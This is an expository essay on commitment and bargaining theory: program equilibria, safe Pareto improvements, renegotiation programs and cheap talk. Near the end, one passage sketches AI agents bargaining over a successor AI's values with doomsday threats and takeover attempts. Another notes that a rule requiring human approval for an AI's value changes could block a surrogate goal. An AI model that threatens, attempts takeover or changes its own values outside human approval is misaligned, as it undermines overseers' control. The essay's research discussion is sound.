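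Players who reason identically still fail to coordinate unless their reasoning leads to matching actions. If both players in the Scheduling Game follow the rule "choose my favourite slot", they clash every time. If both follow the rule "choose the lowest-numbered slot", they meet and player 1 gets 3, but player 2 then has a reason to prefer a different rule.

### Whether capable agents would predict each other

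Each of these failures depends on Alice and Bob being uncertain about each other. One argument against expecting these failures is that rational agents learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeatedly play the same game and update their beliefs rationally eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, if their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others do.

This is a good reason to expect equilibrium between, say, trading programs that deal with each other thousands of times a day, but a weaker one when two agents face a single bargain with much higher stakes than any before it. Bob's past decisions reflected beliefs about other agents that he has since revised, so his record is consistent with many guesses Alice could make about how he will act now. The most direct evidence would be his program, but she may have a strategic reason not to look at it before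 she commits.

Alice might instead predict Bob by imagining herself in his place. This works if he has only one rational choice, but in the Scheduling Game, a player should be firm if it thinks the other's chance of yielding is above 1/3 and accommodate the other if it thinks the chance is below 1/3. Neither belief is a mistake in itself. More realistically, rational agents may fall into several groups, and each agent may be able to accurately predict only the members of its own group.

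These replies allow for agreement in many cases. Shared training, a common designer or a long history together could put two agents in the same group. The argument for miscoordination is strongest for agents that develop separately and first meet over something important.

### Updateless agents and the use of information

Some decision theorists reject the idea that a rational agent would avoid information. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, even if another action now looks better. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for learning something. He thinks the punishing agent must lose by doing so.

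This is a strong objection to the clause in Alice's program. An updateless Bob can read the program, see that it demands 80 from anyone who has read it, and still demand 50. Alice then gets nothing, so if she knew Bob was updateless, she had no reason to include the clause.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can safely learn, but he thinks the difficulty is deciding how much their actions should depend on what they learn. Reading Alice's program does nothing to prevent a clash if Bob's demand ignores it. Bob can avoid a clash by making his demand depend on her program, but Alice may then be able to exploit him. Soto argues that the best degree of dependence varies with which other agents are likely, so no rule can set it regardless of the agent's beliefs.

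Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may therefore choose incompatible policies. If each ignores the other's demand to keep its own bargaining power, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves.

Soto also questions the argument that a superintelligence would be clever enough to solve this problem. As a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at beating a human at Go, but beating a copy of itself gets no easier. More intelligent agents may find better ways both to coordinate and to take a larger share. Soto's comparison shows that greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee agreement, though it gives no reason to think that exploitation will improve faster than coordination.

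### The logical handshake

Another proposal is meant to make adaptation safe by adding a penalty. Each program looks for a joint policy that is good for both sides and checks whether the other program will carry out its part. If it will, both follow the policy. This is called a logical handshake, because the programs reach agreement by reasoning about each other instead of exchanging messages. If the handshake fails, each program chooses the best policy for its own author among those that hold the other program to slightly less than it would have received from the handshake.

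In the Scheduling Game, suppose Alice is player 1 and thinks that a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is best. This gives each player 2 on average. If Bob's program will follow the coin toss, so will hers. If Bob's program always chooses slot 2, hers joins it 60% of the time and otherwise chooses another slot. Bob then averages 1.8, which is less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss. Alice averages 0.6. She could get 1 by always joining him, but then Bob would get 3 and have an incentive to insist on slot 2.

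With this design, Alice can read Bob's program without giving him a reason to be stubborn. If both submit such programs and consider the coin toss best, they are in equilibrium, since neither can get more than 1.8 by submitting a different program.

The handshake fails if Alice and Bob disagree about what is best. Suppose Bob thinks they should meet at slot 2 because his schedule is tighter. His program checks for agreement on slot 2, Alice's checks for agreement on the coin toss, and both fall back on penalties. Alice's penalty is meant to teach Bob that he would do better under her standard. But Bob may have committed to penalising any standard too far from his own, in which case her insistence leaves both worse off.

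Soto compares the differing beliefs of updateless agents to differing notions of fairness, and the handshake is vulnerable to these differences. The handshake is a good policy for Alice if she expects most other agents to share her standard or adjust to it, but another policy may be better if she expects them to punish it. Agents that start out confident in each other's cooperation could complete the handshake easily, while agents with less compatible expectations might never attempt it.

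### Economic models of rival commitments

Economists have studied a similar contest between people, who can't usually inspect each other's plans but can make it hard for themselves to back down. The approach goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The book chapter *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes his example of a union that plans to insist on $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Union officials stir up the members before the talks, which makes it harder for the officials to accept less than $2.

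Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalized this idea. The players make demands, and each then privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that if high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement.

A simpler model shows why commitments that often fail can cause conflict. Suppose two players would divide 100 units equally if neither were committed. Each can try to commit to taking everything, and an attempt succeeds half the time. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets all 100. If both succeed, they get nothing. Player 1's average payoffs, before any cost of trying, are:

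| | Player 2 doesn't try | Player 2 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 doesn't try | 50 | 25 |
| Player 1 tries | 75 | 37.5 |

Trying is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, as long as the attempt itself lowers player 1's payoff by less than 12.5. The same is true for player 2, so both try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and lose everything. The commitment devices have created a Prisoner's Dilemma.

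Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed models of this kind in 2008. If each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, where *q* is less than 1, and the cost of trying is low enough, repeatedly removing inferior strategies leaves only one outcome, in which the players conflict with probability *q*². If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain. One player takes everything in two of them, and conflict is very likely in the third. With a commitment cost of 1 unit in the example above, each player in the third outcome commits 98% of the time, so they clash about 96% of the time and end up with 1 unit each on average.

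Unreliable commitments thus remove the selection problem in this model, but only by making some conflict unavoidable. In the survey *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen (2022) treats this unavoidable inefficiency as the main finding of recent work on costly commitments that may fail.

Experiments suggest that people are less aggressive than such models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let players commit to rejecting certain proposals before an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Responders used commitments to get more, but not as much as the theory predicted. This result comes from one kind of game, and AI agents may not show the same restraint as people.

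A player can also benefit from restraint if today's deal affects tomorrow's. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies players who divide a new unit each period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss in payoff to commit to a share. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached (the status quo).

When the players' choices can't affect the status quo, any player who commits demands the whole unit. Suppose the status quo is an equal division. Nobody pays to commit to half or less, because staying flexible gives at least as much. Anyone who commits therefore demands more than half, and any two such demands are incompatible. A demand for 60% fails as often as a demand for the whole unit, so a player who commits might as well demand the whole unit.

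Pei proves that when each deal sets the next status quo, there are equilibria in which both players commit to demanding half in almost every period, if they are patient and the cost of committing is low. A player who stays flexible to avoid that cost risks letting the other take everything and set a lasting precedent. For these incentives to work, the players must sometimes stay flexible or demand everything, but they do so less often as they become more patient and the cost falls. Pei does not prove that players must reach one of these equilibria.

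In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) obtains a single division by letting players back down if they take a penalty. Players announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. The penalty for accepting grows with how far the player has to retreat. If neither accepts, they make new demands in the next period.

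A moderate demand therefore weakens the other side's commitment. Suppose player 2 demands 60 of 100 units and loses half a unit for every unit it concedes. If player 1 demands 70, player 2 must concede 30 to accept, which leaves it with 30 − 15 = 15. If player 1 demands 50, player 2 concedes only 10 and is left with 50 − 5 = 45. Player 2 is much more likely to hold out against the demand for 70.

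Dutta assumes that players never carry out a plan if both would prefer another available one. Under this assumption, they agree immediately. As the loss from conceding becomes very large, the possible divisions narrow to one, which splits the gains in a fixed ratio that depends on the players' patience and their relative losses from conceding. Ehud Kalai proposed the family of fixed-ratio solutions in 1977. It includes the egalitarian solution, in which the players gain equally.

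This result lets two players settle the split without first choosing a standard of fairness, but they must know each other's preferences, patience and costs. The result also assumes that they always move to a plan they both prefer, which gives them some of the ability to coordinate that Alice and Bob lack. Once Alice and Bob have locked in their programs, they can't back down unless the programs allow it.

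Bargaining also depends on how well each player observes the other's offers. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* studies ultimatum bargaining in which the responder sees the offer imperfectly. If the responder always accepted, the proposer could offer almost nothing and blame the poor signal, so the responder must sometimes reject. The noisier the signal, the greater the risk of rejection, even when both players know each other's preferences. When players take turns making offers, each does better if the other sees its offers more precisely and if it sees the other's offers less precisely. Similarly, before T, Alice and Bob each want to make their own commitments visible and avoid seeing the other's.

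## Limiting the cost of disagreement without settling it

Players who can't make their demands compatible may still be able to change what happens when the demands clash. Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair division, and both would avoid the destruction. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which alters the players' strategies in a way that leaves none of them worse off, whatever the original strategies were.

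### Bargaining without armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army. They call this the Demand Game, although it differs from Nash's game of dividing 100 units. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell:

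| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. If both arm and demand the desert, they go to war and get −3 each.

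Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, whom it trusts to bargain better than it could. It can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. But the two parliaments can jointly change the delegates' instructions so that each must choose, without an army, between demanding and refraining. If both demand, the parliaments reward each delegate as if there had been a war, at −3, although each country gets 1.

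| Delegates' choices | Countries' payoffs in the original game | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the delegates make the same choices in both cases, both countries gain when both delegates demand, and nothing changes otherwise.

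The artificial penalty keeps the delegates bargaining as they would have with armies. If the parliaments rewarded them according to the countries' true payoffs, each delegate would always demand, because demanding without an army would carry no penalty. Both countries would then get 1, so a country that had expected 2 from the original game would refuse the arrangement.

### Two assumptions about the delegates

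The argument depends on the delegates behaving alike in the two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this from two assumptions:

- Delegates never choose an action that is strictly worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
- If two games contain no such actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs, delegates play them in the same way.

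In the original game, every action without an army is strictly worse than the same action with one. Removing the worse actions leaves four outcomes, and the delegates' rewards for these match the ones under the new instructions. The delegates should therefore demand in the new game exactly when they would have demanded in the original one.

This works even if the delegates are bad at coordinating. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who look up each game in a book with one page for every distinct pattern of payoffs. The delegates may have different books. If both find "demand" on the relevant page, they would have started a war in the original game but clash harmlessly in the new one.

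One objection is that names and context influence real decisions, as focal points show. A diplomat who would hesitate to order an invasion might readily send an unarmed leader to claim the desert, even if the personal rewards were identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game, so their assumption wouldn't apply to games that differ in such context. The assumption is therefore easier to defend for software that responds only to payoffs than for human diplomats.

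The new instructions must also be conditional. If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade and get a payoff of 5. Each parliament therefore submits an instruction to play the new game if the other parliament's instruction is identical, and to demand with an army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can arise in a program equilibrium in this way, provided that default play gives each player at least its min-max value. But the two parliaments then have to submit identical texts, as players who use CliqueBot do.

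In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extend the approach to an outsider who decides which game a group will play. The outsider might want to benefit one player, the whole group or itself, and it has to compare the games without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach in each.

### Choosing among safe improvements

In another version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, players can attach any feasible payoffs to the delegates' choices, so the parliaments don't have to replace war with an outcome worth 1 to each country. Aliceland might propose that if both delegates demand the desert, Aliceland gets it, for payoffs of 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Bobbesia would still do better than in a war, so this is also an SPI. Bobbesia might propose the reverse.

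There may be several safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. If the parliaments' instructions don't match and each falls back on demanding with an army, war is certain. The parliaments could choose a milder fallback and let the delegates play the original game, but that may also lead to war.

For example, suppose the parliaments choose the milder fallback. If each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, both demand it one time in sixteen. The average payoffs would be:

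| What replaces war | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 for each country | 1 | 1 |
| Aliceland gets the desert | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Bobbesia gets the desert | 0.94 | 1.06 |

Each country gains about 0.12 by getting its own favourite SPI instead of the other's, but loses at least 0.19 if they can't agree on one. The disagreement is small here because a clash is unlikely. If both parliaments were sure that their delegates would clash, choosing what replaces war would amount to choosing who gets the desert.

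Replacing a war with a lottery raises the same problem. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives an example in which one side accepts only a lottery based on its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only even odds. If the stronger side would win 70% of the time, they are in effect arguing over a fifth of the territory's value, and they will fight if they can't agree.

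Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest that a player could submit a compliant instruction, which accepts any SPI the other side demands as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. This works if exactly one side is compliant. But the other side then chooses the SPI, so each player would prefer the other to be compliant.

Sometimes one player can make an improvement alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a lawyer, Alice, negotiating a contract with Bob. Alice can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which gives both of them less flexibility. If Alice can credibly promise not to use loopholes, Bob no longer has a reason to insist on simplicity. In their example, this raises each player's payoff by exactly 1 for every combination of demands.

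In this case, nobody has to match a text or choose between rival proposals, and Bob can check afterwards whether Alice kept her promise. But Alice and Bob can still demand too much and fail to get a good deal. Many games also offer no such improvement, and deciding whether a game has one that players can reach just by giving up actions is NP-complete.

Another of their proposals uses no delegates, whose instructions the other side might find hard to verify. Two countries dispute a seaway. By default, if one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, each gets −10. In the proposed "token game", the countries first assign a lottery over real outcomes to each pair of choices. Each country then writes "navy" or "announcement" on paper, they reveal their choices together, and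 they carry out the lottery for that pair.

The lotteries turn a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, so a country confident of getting 5 loses nothing by taking part. Payoffs of 2, 0 and −10 become 3.2, 2 and −4.

The countries still have to agree on the lotteries. A different set could give country 1 a payoff of 5.5 and country 2 a payoff of 1.5 when only country 1 writes "navy", and payoffs of 2 and 5, respectively, when only country 2 does. With suitable lotteries for the other two cases, neither country would ever do worse than by default, but country 2 would prefer the symmetric version.

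### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues bring SPIs into program games, where each player has beliefs about the other's program and maximises its expected payoff. They start with whatever program a player would otherwise have submitted, which they call its default, and wrap it in a renegotiation program:

```
if other_program is a renegotiation program:
    outcome = result of our defaults playing each other
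    if both programs name the same improvement on outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
    else:
        play my part of outcome
else:
    run my default against other_program
```

The first line checks the other program's form to see whether it renegotiates. If it doesn't, the last line runs the default as usual. If it does, this program works out what the two defaults would have done against each other. Each player's program contains a rule that assigns an improvement to every outcome worth improving. If both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they act as their defaults would have.

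In the Scheduling Game, two firm defaults choose slots 1 and 2, and both players get 0. If both rules replace this clash with a meeting in slot 3, each player gets 1. The programs still choose slots 1 and 2 first. If one default had yielded, the players would have met in the other's slot.

The replacement can itself be a conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands but replace the doomsday device with attempts by both agents to take over by other means, which are less destructive.

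DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that being willing to renegotiate won't weaken their bargaining position. If two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default. A renegotiation program then does exactly as well as its default when the other program doesn't renegotiate or names a different improvement, and at least as well when both name the same one. So a player loses nothing by using one. They also assume that players prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same.

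This gives each player a reason to use some renegotiation program, but it doesn't make them choose the same one. If player 1 would replace a clash with slot 3 and player 2 would replace it with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, they stay with the clash and get 0, even though either proposal would be better for both.

### Announcing a set of acceptable outcomes

A player can make a match more likely by naming several improvements. In *conditional set-valued renegotiation*, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a rule called the *selection function* picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, the programs produce the default outcome.

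Suppose player 1 will accept slot 1, worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and any outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player and no worse than the clash. Player 2 does the same for slot 2, worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Neither accepts the other's favourite slot, but both accept all the outcomes that give each player at most 1. The best of these is meeting in slot 3, where each gets 1.

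Player 1 kept its chance of a better outcome, because the selection function could have chosen slot 1 if player 2's set had also included it.

Adding an outcome to a set can still hurt the player who adds it. Suppose player 2's program accepts slot 3 and also a lottery with an even chance of meeting in slot 1 and no meeting otherwise. The lottery is worth 1.5 on average to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If player 1's set contains the lottery but not slot 3, the players get the lottery. If player 1 adds slot 3, the selection function might choose that instead, and player 1's expected payoff would drop from 1.5 to 1.

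This is why the sets are conditional. Each program can read the other and decide what to offer it. Player 1 can offer slot 3 to programs with which it would otherwise get nothing, and withhold it from programs that would have agreed to the lottery.

### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues use these programs to set a lower bound on both players' payoffs. They find the lowest payoff each player gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome. This pair of payoffs is the *Pareto meet minimum*, a term based on Matthew Rabin's work on communication before a game.

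In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, which player 1 gets at slot 2 and player 2 gets at slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which the players can reach by meeting in slot 3. If they miscoordinate, both get 0.

To reach this floor, each player adds certain outcomes to its set. Suppose the players would otherwise clash and get 0. Player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These range from slot 3 to slot 1, including lotteries between the two. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and player 2 at least 1. The two additions share only one pair of payoffs, (1, 1), so the players are sure to find an outcome at least that good.

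Player 2 gains very little from player 1's additions, since none gives player 2 more than it would get if player 1 had its way. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that player 2 therefore has no reason to bargain harder in response. If player 1 also offered the coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, player 2 would have a reason to stop accepting slot 1 and hold out for the toss.

Their main theorem, Theorem 3, makes this precise. It assumes that the players can use lotteries or other continuous choices, and that the selection function is *transitive*. This means that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the current choice never leads to a choice that is worse for anyone. It also assumes that each player is certain of two things about the other's program:

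- A program that never renegotiates treats a set-valued renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- If a player adds only outcomes of the kind just described, the other program doesn't withdraw any outcome from its own set in response, though it may add some of the same outcomes.

Under these assumptions, the theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its Pareto meet minimum payoff. If every player extends its program in this way, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its Pareto meet minimum payoff.

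The proof compares how player 1's old and extended programs do against each program that player 1 thinks player 2 might use. If player 2's program accepts none of the added outcomes, the outcome stays the same. If it accepts some, the new outcome is at least as good for both players as the old one. Player 1 therefore can't do worse by extending its program, however wrong its beliefs are about what player 2 will demand, as long as it is right that player 2 won't punish the extension.

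This doesn't show that a player must gain by extending its program. Player 1 might be just as happy to add only slot 1, its favourite. If player 2 added only slot 2, their sets might not overlap and the players would clash. To rule this out, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players include extra outcomes whenever doing so leaves their expected payoff unchanged. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which is reasonable for players who would like to avoid pointless conflict.

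### How much the guarantee is worth

In general, the theorem's guarantee can't be raised above the Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players may gain almost nothing beyond it even if they renegotiate over many rounds, with each round improving on the last. Under mild conditions on the game, for any margin, however small, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave both players within that margin of the minimum.

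Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to concede almost everything in the last round. Player 1 then does best by making tiny concessions until then. If player 2 expects the same of player 1, both make tiny concessions throughout. In the Scheduling Game, they might end with 1.01 each, although a coin toss between their favourite slots would give them 2 each. Every round improves both payoffs, and both players are acting rationally given their beliefs.

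The minimum can be low. In Nash's game of dividing 100 units, one efficient outcome gives everything to player 1 and another gives everything to player 2, so each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0. Players also get 0 when their demands clash, so the theorem guarantees them no more than a clash would give them. It becomes useful if a clash also does damage, such as a strike in which each side loses 30 units, because it then rules out outcomes that leave both sides below 0.

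The guarantee is even weaker in the original Demand Game, where a country can get −5 in an efficient outcome if it has no army and its neighbour does. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (−5, −5), below the −3 that each country gets from war, so the theorem doesn't rule out war. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's conference version, war gives each country −5, so the Pareto meet minimum is no higher than the payoff from war.

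The guarantee thus protects players from outcomes worse than giving in completely. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, in which each side would rather yield to any demand than see both sides annihilated. The guarantee is valuable there because it rules out annihilation even if the sides never agree on a division. In smaller conflicts, players who want to do better than complete surrender still have to coordinate on something more specific.

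Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness also guarantees this minimum if both agents follow it. According to Macé and colleagues, he didn't prove that each agent would choose to follow it for its own benefit, which is the kind of result their theorem is meant to establish.

### What the programs still have to share

The players don't have to agree in advance on an improvement, a standard of fairness or a division, as long as they use the same template so that their programs recognise each other. If one player wrote an equally accommodating program in a form that the other's program didn't recognise, both programs would fall back on their defaults.

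The template also requires a separable default that the other program can run to completion. The programs must describe outcomes in the same way, since they have to find the overlap between two sets. Each player must also know the other's payoffs for every outcome, because the Pareto meet minimum depends on them. DiGiovanni and colleagues think they can extend the method to players with private information about payoffs, but their theorem doesn't cover this case.

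Both programs must also use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agreeing on one is a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language, and does not bring back the bargaining problem, even though one function might pick player 1's favourite outcome from every overlap and another might pick player 2's. The function has no influence if the overlap contains a single outcome, so players can narrow their sets to reproduce under one function any result they would have reached under another.

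Suppose both players accept slots 1 and 2, and the function under discussion would choose slot 2. If they adopt a function that favours slot 1, both can remove slot 1 from their sets, and they will still meet in slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a procedure in which each player prepares a program for every possible selection function. One player then names a function and the others can repeat it. If the players expect the same results whichever function they use, nobody has a reason to refuse the one named.

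The argument shows that players could adjust their sets to cancel out the effect of a selection function, but not that both would expect this. If player 1 believes that player 2 will leave slot 1 in its set, it has a reason to hold out for the function that favours slot 1. If both sets are fixed, the choice of function is worth 2 points to each player. Agreeing on the function is therefore a pure coordination problem only while both players can still revise their sets and expect each other to do so.

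The Pareto meet minimum is less exposed to this problem, because the theorem holds for every transitive selection function. Two players who have agreed on a function get the floor even if that function is biased. But if they had not agreed and their programs used different functions, one program could play its part of a meeting in slot 1 and the other its part of a meeting in slot 2, and they would clash again.

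### Doubts about the guarantee

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda sets out research plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent severe conflicts between AI systems. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default but isn't certain they will, and questions several of the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem assumes that players choose their programs independently. In practice, one player might announce a commitment early to influence the other, and advanced agents might respond both to a commitment and to the beliefs or decision theory that produced it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without simultaneous choices, but says it needs checking. Macé and colleagues note the related restriction that each agent must either think its own choice is negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence. This excludes agents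 that expect each other to reason alike and act on that expectation.

The belief that nobody will punish willingness to renegotiate is also open to doubt, because the argument for it assumes that players respond to detailed information about each other's programs. A player who fears exploitation might instead refuse to look at the details and check only whether the other program uses SPIs at all. If that player thinks SPI users are easier to exploit, it might refuse to renegotiate and demand more from all of them. The limits on what player 1 offers would then not protect player 1.

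The published algorithm also has a flaw, which DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with finding. An extended program offers the fallback to any program that uses set-valued renegotiation, however hard that program bargains. Suppose player 2 would have accepted slot 1, for a payoff of 1, because refusing risked a clash worth 0. Once player 1's program offers slot 3 as a fallback, player 2 can refuse slot 1 and still get 1, so it loses nothing by holding out for slot 2. Player 1's payoff, however, may fall from 3 to 1.

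DiGiovanni suggests that player 1's program offer the fallback only if player 2's program bargains no harder than it would have against a program with no fallback. Player 2 would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder. This looks like a simple repair, but when the agenda appeared, nobody had formally confirmed that it works. Until someone does, the theorem's second assumption about beliefs has to rule out the harder bargaining that the algorithm seems to encourage.

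The repair would depend even more on verifying what a program would have done against a different program. In a program game, a player can work this out by running or analysing the other player's code. It is much harder to establish how a government, or an AI system whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, would have bargained under other circumstances.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards that a player might want the other side to meet. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but choose that figure only because it expects the SPI to soften any conflict. If it had known that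 the other side would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. This agent meets the first standard but not the second.

Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically when players choose them independently, because the default stays the same whatever the other side submits. They don't stop a program's author from choosing a bolder default in the first place, much as people who expect insurance cover may take more risks. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence, which would rule this out, is necessary.

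A *surrogate goal* can reduce the need for such checks. An agent makes its successor slightly more averse to some harmless event than to real harm. Anyone who wants to extort something from the successor then does better to threaten the harmless event. If the successor refuses and the threatener follows through, the original agent loses nothing it cared about. The other side would need to verify that the successor has the new goal and makes its own decisions, which may be easier than reconstructing how it would have bargained without that goal.

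Surrogate goals, however, arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first has nothing to lose by making them reckless, whereas a successor that already has the surrogate goal does. DiGiovanni also warns that well-meant restrictions could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal later. For example, a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval would prevent this if the AI could no longer reach anyone to ask.

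Even if all these technical questions have good answers, a more general problem remains. Oesterheld has pointed out that showing an SPI to be better for everyone than the default doesn't show that players will choose it, because they may have other options. Aliceland's parliament might accept that disarmed bargaining is better than armed bargaining and still prefer to order its delegate to demand the desert under all circumstances. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by defining improvements on every program a player might submit, so that no single default has a special status. This solves the problem only if each player would choose to renegotiate, which again depends on what the players believe about each other.

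## Whether non-binding messages can select an equilibrium

Players who need a common file, template or division could discuss it before submitting. Kalai and colleagues expected such cheap talk to bring a buyer and a seller to the same contract, even though it doesn't directly change their payoffs or bind them. This can work only if each side has some reason to believe the other and they have a way to resolve conflicting proposals.

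### Statements worth believing

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who leave work in separate cars and want to eat together at one of the town's three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

Roberto has good reason to believe her. Susan wants him to think she is going to Eatery 2 if she is, but not if she is going somewhere else, because he would then go to the wrong place. Farrell and Rabin call a statement with this property *self-signalling*. It is also *self-committing*, meaning that once Susan thinks Roberto believes her, going to Eatery 2 is her best choice.

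A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has neither property. A player who plans to defect also wants the other to cooperate, and even if the other believes the promise, the player who made it gains by breaking it.

A commitment device makes non-binding messages more useful because players can discuss which programs to submit. Suppose player 1 sends player 2 a copy of CliqueBot and says, "I'll submit this file." If player 2 believes the message, both players do best by submitting the file. If player 1 is lying and plans to defect, the message doesn't help, because player 1 gets a payoff of 1 against player 2's CliqueBot, the same as if player 2 had planned to defect all along.

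### Announcements when interests conflict

The players may also disagree about which file to use. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied this kind of conflict between two firms that could enter a market with room for only one. Each firm prefers to be the one that enters, but both do better if exactly one enters than if both or neither do. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that this assumes a firm benefits when its rival enters, which makes sense if entering raises the rival's costs in another market where they compete.

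Economists call such a game a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. The first two slots of the Scheduling Game have the same structure. Meeting in slot 1 gives the players payoffs of 3 and 1, meeting in slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and missing each other gives them nothing.

In Farrell's model, both players announce their plans at the same time. If they name the same slot, they meet there. Otherwise they ignore the announcements and announce again. If they run out of rounds, they choose as if they had never talked. Farrell also assumes that both players use the same strategy, because nothing distinguishes their roles.

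Without talk, each player goes to its favourite slot 75% of the time. Going there earns 3 a quarter of the time, and giving way earns 1 three quarters of the time, so both choices average 0.75. With one round of talk, each player announces its favourite 90% of the time. Players insist more often in this round because they may still meet if their announcements conflict.

| Rounds of talk | Chance of meeting | Average payoff for each player |
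|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| One | 48.8% | 0.975 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 50% | Approaches 1 |

Farrell concluded that cheap talk can't guarantee coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly. If each player's favourite slot were worth 1.1 instead of 3, unlimited talk would lead them to choose the same slot about 95% of the time. Enough talk would remove the risk of missing each other only if they had no preference between the slots.

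The players could do better by using their messages to toss a coin, as the parties disputing an indivisible item did with sealed envelopes. Each would say "odd" or "even", and they would meet in slot 1 if the words matched and in slot 2 if they differed. Each player would then get 2 on average. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this is an equilibrium but think players are more likely to argue for their favourites. The players would also first have to agree to read their messages as a coin toss.

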